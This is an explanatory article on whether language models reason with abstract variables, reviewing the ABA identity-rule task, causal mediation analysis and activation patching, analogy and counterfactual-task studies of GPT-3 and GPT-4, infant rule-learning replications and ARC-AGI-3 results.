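# Do Language Models Reason with Abstract Symbols? The Evidence from Causal Mediation and Circuit Analysis

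## What would count as symbolic reasoning in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. After training on trillions of words and fragments, these models can continue patterns that almost certainly weren't in their training data, including patterns of meaningless fragments. Researchers disagree about how they do this. Some think models use abstract variables, which are internal representations of an item's role that stay the same whatever item fills it, much as *x* in algebra can stand for any number. Others think models rely on statistics closer to the surface of the text, such as which fragments tend to follow which, and at what distance.

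Much of the evidence for variables comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who looked inside 13 openly available models. Their simplest task uses prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first two lines are in-context examples, solved instances included in the prompt. Both follow the identity rule ABA, a pattern defined only by which items are the same, so the right completion of the third line is "ks". If the examples had followed ABB, the right completion would have been "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion parameters, completes 95% of such prompts correctly.

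### From the prompt to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens rather than letters. Each token is a word or a piece of a word, such as "ilege" or "ptest", from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt above is 16 tokens long, including separators and line breaks. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training.

That vector is the start of the residual stream. Each of the 16 positions has one running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and 64 attention heads. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform what the stream holds at "ks" but can't move it to another position. The attention heads move information between positions.

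A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors there: a query, a key and a value. For position *i* it compares the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. It then forms the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, passes that through one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, while values settle what comes.

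The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, the final "^", which starts as just the vector for a separator. To produce "ks", attention heads must bring that token's identity from three positions back, either directly or through a position in between. "Ixe" is closer and, as a token, no worse a candidate. Much of the dispute is about what the query encodes when it selects "ks" over "Ixe".

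After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and then computes probabilities from them. A forward pass is one run of the network over the prompt, from tokens to logits. To write a longer text, the model appends a token to the prompt and runs again.

A language model could reason with symbols in the text it writes or inside a single forward pass. Developers train many current models to reason in writing before they answer, and call the written steps a chain of thought. A model that writes "the pattern is ABA, the first item is ks" has written its variable into the text, where later forward passes can read it. The completion of the prompt above is a single token, so the model has to compute it in one forward pass, between the first layer and the last. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe operates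 inside a forward pass. A model with no variables there might still handle them in writing, though each written token is itself the product of a forward pass, and something in that pass has to keep track of what stands for what.

### Three properties of a symbol

A program of two lines does the same job as the prompt:

```
a, b = "ks", "ixe"
print(a, b, a)
```

The second line is the ABA rule. It would stay the same if the first line read "ptest" and "yi". This is invariance, meaning that the representation of a role does not change with whatever fills it. The second line also contains a name rather than "ks" itself, and the computer follows that name to the place in memory where the content is stored. This is indirection, the use of a variable as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. The first line links the name to the content, which is variable binding. A programmer writes that link explicitly,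 but a language model's weights don't change after training, so it has to make the link anew from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues base their argument on the first two properties and treat the third as a precondition. All three can be tested, though some tests are much weaker than others.

Researchers can test for invariance by comparing the vectors that a role produces in different settings. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. The experimenters generated 1,000 random programs with variables named *a* to *z*, took the layer-20 vectors wherever a variable occurred, and projected them onto a plane. The occurrences of each variable formed a separate, tight cluster, even when the surrounding code was very different. The paper treats this as proof of abstract variable types, but a network that represented only the letter would also produce clusters, because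 every point in the cluster for *a* comes from a place where the letter *a* appears in the text. The ABA task is a stricter test because "iac", "ptest" and "ks" share only a role.

An account of indirection has to show that the model moves a pointer separately from the content it points to. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way this happens, in prompts that pair up items and then ask for one of them. For example, a prompt might link a name to an object and later ask whose object it was. The model copies a pointer to the name to the object's position. When the question mentions the object, the model copies the pointer to that mention and then to the last position, where it follows the pointer back to the name and retrieves it.

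Yang and colleagues base their account of binding on Feng and Steinhardt (2024), who found that models keep track of pairs by adding the same index vector, called a binding ID, to both members. Yang and colleagues assume that a model ties the variable A to "ks" in a similar way, by adding the variable's vector to the residual stream at that token's position. They point out that this requires separate slots, which a transformer has because it keeps one vector per token.

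A representation can have some of these properties without the others. A vector that encoded "this prompt follows ABA" would be the same whichever tokens the prompt used, so it would pass a test of invariance, but it would not point to anything. It would only label the rule, and another mechanism would have to turn that label into "ks".

### The classical dispute

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple connected units. They compared how a classical machine and a connectionist machine infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes the expression "A&B" on a tape. This expression contains "A" as a part, and a single operation derives P from any expression of the form P&Q. In the connectionist machine, one node stands for "A&B" and excites another node that stands for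 "A". The first node has no parts that correspond to the parts of its label, and the machine would run the same way with different labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn drew two requirements for a classical system from this contrast. Its representations must have constituent structure, with complex ones built out of simpler ones, and its processes must be sensitive to that structure. They added that the physical counterparts of the symbols must cause the system's behaviour. A variable that a researcher can read off a language model's activations therefore fails their test if it makes no difference to the model's output.

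Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument concerns systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, while a network, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, could easily understand one sentence but not the other. Griffiths and colleagues divide the critics into those who built networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible and those who argued that people are less systematic than the two had thought. Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network can in principle implement some key properties of a symbol system.

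Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical machine, just as neurons might. They objected to networks as an account of thinking at the level of representations. So if a transformer turned out to use variables, they could fairly count it as support for their view. They could also say that it falls short, because the A in ABA is an atom, with no internal parts, and the three properties above are a weaker requirement than constituent structure.

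The psychologist Gary Marcus moved the argument from sentence structure to variables. He thought the simple networks of the day could not represent variables or relations between them, and so could not extend a pattern to items outside their training. He made the case for symbols in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The ABA task derives from an earlier experiment that Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues published in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999).

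### The infants and the syllables

Each infant first heard two minutes of synthetic speech containing 16 three-syllable "sentences", with three repetitions of each. The sentences followed an ABA pattern ("ga ti ga", "li na li") for half the infants and an ABB pattern ("ga ti ti") for the other half. Each infant then heard 12 test sentences using only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Half of these followed the pattern the infant had heard before. A light flashed beside the loudspeaker, and the experimenters timed how long the infant looked towards it while each sentence played. An infant who had learned the pattern should look longer when a sentence broke it.

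Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sentences, for 9.0 seconds on average against 6.3 for the consistent ones. A second experiment removed a possible cue from voiced and unvoiced consonants, and the result was the same, again in 15 of 16 infants. The third tested a more serious rival explanation, that infants might have learned no rule and only noticed that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. It compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants still told them apart. Marcus and colleagues also ran simulations with a simple recurrent network, a standard model of the time. The network failed because it adjusted its connections for each word separately and had nothing to apply to a new one. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract rules over placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

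The result became a textbook finding, but it has not replicated well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, obtained the original sound files and tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds during inconsistent sentences and 6.52 during consistent ones. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, analysed data from 650 infants aged five to twelve months, tested in 30 laboratories. They also found no effect, and their data were about 30 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Differences from the original study leave some room to defend its result. The Dutch infants heard English sounds, which may have distracted them, and the larger project used new recordings, with only 19 of its infants closely matching the likely original conditions. Still, as Visser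 and colleagues point out, a general capacity for rules over arbitrary items should not depend on such details.

The failed replications undermine the evidence about infants but not the task design, which researchers adopted for language models.

### What arbitrary tokens rule out

Marcus and colleagues argued that tracking only which syllable follows which cannot help a learner in the test, because every transition there is new. Yang and colleagues get the same effect by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and ensuring that no two examples in a prompt share a token. "Ks" and "ixe" may well be weakly associated in the training text, but such associations cannot consistently favour the right answer over many random prompts.

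The simplest kind of pattern matching within the prompt would also fail on this task. Researchers have found attention heads, called induction heads, that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. At the final "^" of the example prompt, the five earlier separators are followed by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", none of which is the right answer.

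Another possible explanation is that the model copies by distance. In every ABA line the third item repeats the token four places before it, and in every ABB line it repeats the token two places before it. A model could learn that distance from the examples without representing A or B at all. The pattern itself is also not new to the model, even when the tokens are odd. Ordinary text and computer code are full of lists and lines in which an item recurs at a regular place, so the training data may have included the same template filled in many different ways.

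Another limit is that arbitrary tokens, which make the test clean, may also bring out a mechanism that the model uses less with ordinary words. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that small models trained on tokens without fixed meanings developed symbolic mechanisms, whereas models in comparable settings with meaningful tokens had developed geometric ones.

Reliable success on the task seems to be weaker evidence of symbol processing than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it "already strongly suggestive". After 1999, several groups built neural networks that reproduced the infants' reported performance, and according to Visser and colleagues, the debate over what such performance means has remained unresolved for 25 years. Three hypotheses remain open, and they make different predictions about what happens inside the model.

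### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, which uses different tokens and follows the rule ABB ("mol ^ tra ^ tra" and so on), and copies the internal vector that should stand for the predicted role. The experimenter then inserts that vector at the corresponding place while the model processes the "ks ^ ixe ^" prompt.

If the model uses variables and pointers, that vector means "the second item" and carries no information about "tra". The output should therefore switch from "ks" to "ixe", a token that is not in the prompt the vector came from, and it should switch about as readily whatever tokens the two prompts contain. Roles should also appear in earlier layers than the token itself. Yang and colleagues propose a three-stage mechanism of this kind, in which early heads turn tokens into variables, middle heads predict the next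 variable, and late heads retrieve the token it stands for.

The model's representations of roles might instead be mixed with content. Its representation of "the second item" would then differ somewhat between a word fragment, a numeral and a name. The transplant would push the output towards "ixe" strongly between prompts with similar tokens and more weakly between prompts with dissimilar ones. A classifier trained to read the role from some tokens would lose accuracy on others, and the model's errors would depend on what fills the roles. Such a result would be consistent with Griffiths and colleagues' view that networks approximate symbolic systems. This possibility is the hardest of the three to refute, because almost any imperfect transfer fits it, and it becomes informative only once someone measures how much the representations depend on content.

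If the surface statistics hypothesis is right, the model has no vector for the role that an experimenter could transplant. The experimenter would move only information about particular tokens, so the output should stay at "ks" or shift towards "tra". Copying by distance is harder to tell from using a variable, because a vector that encoded "two places back" would also change "ks" to "ixe", whatever the tokens were. To separate the two, the experimenter has to change the spacing, for instance by doubling the separators in one of the two prompts. A distance would then lead to the wrong place, while a role defined by which items match would still lead to the right one. Even then, the distinction is less sharp than the names of the hypotheses suggest, because Yang and colleagues themselves suppose that the early heads they identify build a variable from a token's relative position within its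 example.

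## How much can test scores on analogies tell us?

Researchers first argued about abstraction in language models by comparing the models' answers to analogy problems with people's. In an analogy problem, the solver sees a change in one set of items and has to find the relation behind it and apply it to another set. The ABA task is similar but simpler.

### GPT-3 against the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on four kinds of analogy. The dispute began with this study, which a journal published in 2023.

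One kind of problem was new. It was a grid of digits with the last cell missing:

```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

Each row goes up by one, so the answer is 6. Harder grids combined up to three rules, or built one column out of the digits in the other two. The format follows Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual test of how well people reason about unfamiliar problems. GPT-3's odds of producing the right answer were 1.88 times those of 40 university students. When both chose from a list of answers, its odds were 6.27 times theirs.

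The second kind was the letter-string analogy, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb and colleagues made the puzzles harder by reversing the second string, doubling its letters or putting other letters in between. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of 57 students, and the problems students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too (the correlation across problem types was 0.70).

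The third kind required finding a word that is to C as B is to A. GPT-3 matched or beat people on three sets of these verbal analogies and did slightly worse on a fourth. The students did clearly better than GPT-3 only on the last kind, where the task was to pick which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training on the tasks. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. But the conclusion also depends on the problems being new to the model. The digit grids were new, but letter-string puzzles had been on the web for years, as Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review.

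### Shuffling the alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put a shuffled alphabet at the top of the prompt and told GPT-3 to use it. They also widened the steps between letters from one place to two. Their 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on the other two, but these only required deleting a repeated letter or putting given letters in order, so it never had to find a new one.

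Researchers call such variants counterfactual tasks, because they keep the reasoning the same but change a convention that is standard in the training text. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such tasks more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of other symbols, and tested 263 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. On problems with three added complications, the gap was small (26% for people, 20% for GPT-4), mainly because people also did badly.

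Lewis and Mitchell also varied the digit grids and the stories. The grids gave the more surprising result.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit grids, last cell missing | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, another cell missing | 77% | 48% |
| Grids with symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, right answer paraphrased | 70% | 72% |

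There were only 18 stories, too few to tell whether paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's scores more than people's. The grids are better evidence. Replacing digits with arbitrary symbols barely changed GPT-4's scores, apart from a small drop on the logic problems, so it was not relying on familiar strings of digits. (The symbol grids left out rules like "goes up by one", since symbols have no order.) Moving the gap lowered its score by 33 percentage points, even though GPT-4 could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions of a test grid. A rule about rows and columns applies whichever cell is missing, whereas continuing a sequence works only when the answer comes last. This drop seems to me stronger evidence against abstract rules in GPT-4 than the results on shuffled alphabets, which introduce other difficulties.

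### One problem in full

Lewis and Mitchell discuss a puzzle that uses Hodel and West's alphabet:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

b f z t  →  b f z n
p d i c  →  ?
```

The letters b, f, z and t are consecutive in this alphabet, and n comes straight after t, so the change replaces the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s comes straight after c, so the answer is p d i s.

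There are several ways to get this wrong. A solver who answers p d i d has found the rule but applied it to the ordinary alphabet, where d follows c. Lewis and Mitchell found such errors in both GPT-3 and GPT-4. The answer p d i n follows a cruder rule, "replace the last letter with n", which also fits the example. In a sample of wrong answers to the simple problems, 39% of people's errors and 22% of GPT-4's followed a valid alternative rule. A solver who found the rule but miscounted by one place would answer p d i e. The answer p d i c s adds a letter instead of replacing one, which suggests that the solver never worked out what had changed. The scoring treats all four answers as equally wrong, though only p d i c s is clear evidence of a failure to find the relation.

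### Is the difficulty in the counting?

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) replies to Hodel and West and to an earlier conference paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. It argues that solving analogies in a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions by counting, and that language models count badly.

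They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which raised its score on the shuffled problems from 21.7% to about the same as people's. It wrote code without being told to, and used it only to look up the positions of letters. When the experimenters told the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but it still did worse than people. When asked directly how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time.

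Lewis and Mitchell had already answered a preprint of this reply. They pointed out that solving the puzzles requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that p is the 21st letter, and that GPT-4 could name the next letter in their altered alphabets every time. They also objected that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, when the inventors of letter-string puzzles had deliberately excluded arithmetic. Webb and colleagues think this conversion counts in the model's favour, since people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones.

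Each side seems to be right about a different half of the puzzle. Applying the rule takes no counting when the step is one letter. The alphabet is in the prompt, so the model only has to find c and copy the letter after it, which is what induction heads do. But the model first has to notice that n is one step after t, and the 10.8% suggests that GPT-4 was very bad at this, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of the model. Webb and colleagues call this a counting problem, but it could just as well be called a failure to see the relation, and seeing relations is what an analogy test is supposed to measure.

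The code result shows that GPT-4 could organise a correct solution once it had the positions. It did so over many forward passes, in writing and with outside help, so the result provides little evidence about whether a single forward pass contains a variable.

### Same logic, different subject

A shuffled alphabet changes the content of a problem but keeps its form. Psychologists have long known that such changes affect people too, and they call this a content effect. For example, people often call this argument valid: all students read; some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although both versions have the same logical form and are invalid.

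Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2 (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024). On arguments like the one above, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On simpler inferences ("if puddles are bigger than seas, then ..."), people and models were both accurate, and the subject matter did not significantly affect their accuracy.

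They also used the Wason selection task. In the classic version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. To test the rule you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall, and the slowest 15% beat chance only on realistic rules. The models also tended to do better on realistic rules, though for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. Two of the larger models beat chance on arbitrary rules as well.

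We would expect content effects if the model's representations mix roles with content, but these effects don't rule out variables. A system could apply an exact rule on some occasions and answer from general knowledge on others, and its average score would depend on the subject matter. Some psychologists explain human content effects this way, proposing a fast, intuitive system and a slow, explicit one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network can show both kinds of behaviour, and that prompting a strong model to reason in writing sometimes reduces its reliance on content. The models may also have learned the effect from text written by people who reason this way.

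So a model's sensitivity to content is not enough to show that it cannot reason abstractly, unless we say the same of people. But in Lewis and Mitchell's study, shuffling the alphabet affected the models on the simplest problems, where it hardly affected people.

### Scores in 2026

These results come from models that are now several generations old. GPT-3 was no longer available by the time Lewis and Mitchell tested the digit grids.

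ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize organisation, is a current test of abstraction. Unlike ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it is interactive. It puts the model in small games without instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best score among leading models was 0.50% at the test's launch earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models.

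In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two verified scores, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%.

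The two figures come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9%, the model scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, so changing the harness alone added 45 points. OpenAI had found a similar effect in its own tests on the public games. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, goes from 13.3% to 38.3% once it can keep its reasoning and condense its history. As with GPT-4 and the code, changing what surrounded the model greatly changed what it could solve.

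Scores like these make it hard to argue that the strongest models succeed only on problems close to their training data. The games are still a narrow test, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Astra also used literal symbols. It kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in which numbers stood for parts of the game and verbs for operations on them. But we can't tell from these notes how any one forward pass worked, and the models that researchers have searched for variables are much smaller than Astra.

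### Why the same answer can have different causes

Even a model that never draws an analogy could get a perfect score on the shuffled alphabet. Suppose the example is x y l k → x y l k w and the model has to extend t n j r in the same way. The right answer, t n j r q, appears letter for letter in the alphabet at the top of the prompt. An induction head could produce it by finding each letter there and copying the next, without ever comparing the two strings. Another mechanism would only have to stop the copying after the fifth letter.

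If the added letter is two steps on, the example becomes x y l k → x y l k b and the right answer is t n j r a. The copying head would still produce t n j r q, but so would a model that had the right rule, "add the letter the same distance away", and wrongly took the distance to be one. In the 2024 preprint of their reply, Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten problems of this type wrong. It had assumed the distance was one instead of using code to measure it. They attribute this to poor counting. They may be right, but a model that was only copying could have given the same nine wrong answers.

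A system can apply an exact rule to wrong information. If the first line of the two-line program for ABA swapped the names, the program would print the wrong item every time, but it would still be using variables. Webb and colleagues say that a full account of analogy in language models will require studying their internal mechanisms.

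## How does causal mediation analysis locate an abstract variable?

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of stroke but also gives many patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Aspirin affects the risk of stroke too. The drug therefore acts on the risk both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. A trial that only compares patients with and without the drug can't separate the direct effect from the effect through aspirin.

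Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined both effects in general terms in 2001. Let x be 1 for a patient who takes the drug and 0 for one who doesn't. M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under treatment x, and Y(x, m) is the risk of stroke under treatment x with an amount m of aspirin.

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Nobody can observe that amount in a patient who never took the drug, so statisticians have to estimate these effects as averages, under certain assumptions. Neural networks are much easier to study because an experimenter can run the same prompt any number of times and set any internal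 value by hand, and so can measure the indirect effect directly.

### Swapping activations between two runs

The network version of this is activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run and observing the output. Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to look for the parts of language models behind gender bias. In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied a variant to factual recall, and Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts who receives something. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and then stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have used it as the test case in many later arguments about patching.

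Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

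Yang and colleagues apply the same procedure to pairs of prompts, c1 and c2:

1. Run the model on c1 and record the logits of two candidate answers.
2. Run the model on c2 and store its internal activations.
3. Run the model on c1 again, but replace one activation with the stored one from c2. Every later layer then works from the altered value.
4. Record the same two logits and compare them with those from step 1.

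The comparison gives the causal mediation score, which they take from Wang and colleagues:

s = (f(c1\*)[y\*] − f(c1\*)[y]) − (f(c1)[y\*] − f(c1)[y])

f(c)[t] is the logit that the model gives to token t after prompt c, and c1\* is c1 with the patch applied. The token y is the correct answer to c1, and y\* is the answer the model should give after the patch if the hypothesis is right. The first bracket is the logit of y\* minus the logit of y in the patched run, and the second is the same difference in the normal run. The difference in the normal run is usually negative, because the model gives the correct answer a higher logit. The score is the amount by which the patch increases this difference.

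Take some invented logits. In the normal run the model gives 12 to "ks" and 8 to "ixe", and after the patch it gives 10 to "ks" and 11 to "ixe". The lead of "ixe" goes from −4 to 1:

s = (11 − 10) − (8 − 12) = 1 + 4 = 5

This is Pearl's indirect effect, with the prompt as the treatment, the patched component as the mediator and the lead of "ixe" as the outcome. The model's input is c1 throughout, but one component is set to the value it would have under c2.

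Yang and colleagues patched at two scales. They first replaced everything that a layer's attention heads and MLP add at one position, leaving the rest of the residual stream alone, to see roughly where the relevant computation happens. They then patched the attention heads one at a time. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, and they used 200 prompt pairs per analysis, so patching every head at a single position takes about a million runs.

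### The two prompt pairs

The difference between the two prompts determines what we can learn from a patch. If only the rule in the solved examples changes and both prompts end with "ks ^ ixe ^", patching can't distinguish a head that represents a role from a late head that writes the literal answer token into the residual stream. The right answer changes from "ks" to "ixe", so the token those late heads write changes too, and patching either kind of head could produce "ixe".

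Yang and colleagues avoid this by also reversing the first two items in every line. I will call the result the abstract pair:

```
c1 (ABA)                c2 (ABB)
iac ^ ilege ^ iac       ilege ^ iac ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest      yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^              ixe ^ ks ^

answer: ks              answer: ks
```

The two prompts follow different rules, but "ks" is the right answer to both. A head that writes the literal token "ks" at the end does so in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Patching a head that represents "the second item" under c2 should shift the output toward "ixe", the second item in the last line of c1. This predicted answer, y\*, is wrong for both of the original prompts.

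Replacing all of c1 with c2 would not change the answer, because the new rule and the new order cancel out. Either one alone would change the answer from "ks" to "ixe". A patch can reveal the rule's effect because it transfers the rule without the order.

The token pair does the opposite. It keeps the rule and changes the answer:

```
c1 (ABA)                c2 (ABA)
iac ^ ilege ^ iac       iac ^ ilege ^ iac
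ptest ^ yi ^ ptest      ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^              ixe ^ ks ^

answer: ks              answer: ixe
```

A head that represents only the role "first item" has the same output in both runs, so patching it should have no effect. Patching a head that writes the literal token should instead change "ks" to "ixe". The experimenters also ran each analysis with the rules swapped and averaged the results.

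They looked for each of their three proposed types of head with one of these pairs, at particular positions:

| Type of head | Prompt pair | Position of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | Abstract | Third item of each solved example |
| Symbolic induction head | Abstract | Final "^" |
| Retrieval head | Token | Final "^" |

The choice of position matters as much as the choice of prompts. The third item of each solved example is the same token in both abstract prompts ("iac" in the first line and "ptest" in the second). A head that only registered the token at that position would have the same output in both runs. A symbol abstraction head should pick up whether that token matches the first or second item of its line, which differs between the two prompts.

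Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on a similar task with prompts that ended in an ordinary token rather than a separator. Patching the last position had an effect, but they discounted it because the token there differed between the two prompts, so the patch might have carried over the token instead of the rule. Yang and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem because the last position always holds "^".

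A high score on the abstract pair shows that a head's output differs between the two rules, that later layers use the difference, and that the difference isn't simply the identity of the answer. It doesn't show what the output encodes, because "the second item", "two tokens back" and "this prompt follows ABB" could each change the answer from "ks" to "ixe". The score therefore locates a candidate for an abstract variable, and other evidence is needed to establish whether it is one.

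### Which scores could be luck?

Some heads will have a positive average score by chance. If none of the 5,120 heads had a real effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 256 false positives. Yang and colleagues use permutation testing to deal with this.

Each prompt pair yields two numbers for each head, the lead of y\* before the patch and the lead after it. If the patch has no effect, the "before" and "after" labels are interchangeable. The experimenters therefore swapped the two numbers at random, with a probability of one half for each pair. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's score. Suppose a head scored 5, 4 and 6 on three prompt pairs, for an average of 5. One shuffle might change the scores to 5, −4 and 6, which average about 2.3. Only one of the eight possible sign combinations gives an average as high as 5, and with 200 pairs such a coincidence would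 be extremely rare.

The experimenters shuffled 5,000 times and set a threshold so that fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced even one head above it. They counted only heads above this threshold as significant. This strict standard controls the family-wise error rate. Because the same threshold applies to every head, the heads with the largest and most variable scores largely determine it, and a head with a small but steady effect can fall below it.

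### A shifted logit, a changed answer and a necessary head

The patch in the invented example changed the answer, but a patch with a score of 0.5 would only have moved the lead of "ixe" from −4 to −3.5, and the model would still have answered "ks". The highest-scoring individual symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B score about 0.5. Yang and colleagues call their heads causally sufficient because changing the heads' outputs changes the model's responses in a predictable way. This is a weak sense of "sufficient", because it can apply to a head that doesn't change any answers.

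*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that a patch can remove much of an answer's lead in logits without changing which answer the model gives. If there are two possible answers and a patch lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of that answer's lead, but the model still gives it. In one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, a patch reduced the lead by 46.7% on average, but only 4.2% of the answers changed as predicted.

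A search through single attention heads that counts only changed answers can miss a computation that the heads perform together. Wu and colleagues also looked for the place where GPT-2 small represents which of the two names in a sentence comes first. When they patched the heads of one middle layer separately, none changed the answers as predicted, but patching the layer's combined attention output changed about 48% of them. I think this is a good reason to search with logits, as Yang and colleagues do, provided that someone then patches the heads as a group and counts the changed answers.

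Researchers use ablation to test whether the model needs a head, because a shift in logits or a changed answer doesn't show that. Ablation means disabling a component to see whether the model still performs the task. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads of each type by their mediation scores and disabled the top head, then the top two, and so on through the whole model. At each step they measured the probability of the right answer on 40 new prompts. For comparison, they also disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and heads chosen at random. The probability fell to zero much sooner when they disabled the high-scoring heads.

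The comparison rules out that the model breaks down whenever it loses a few heads. It shows that the model depends on these heads as a group, but not that it depends on each one. It also gives little evidence about what the heads do. If some of them tracked where one line ends and the next begins, removing them would also ruin performance on the task, even though they would not represent a variable. Interpreting the ablation therefore depends on the mediation scores, which link the same heads to the difference between the rules.

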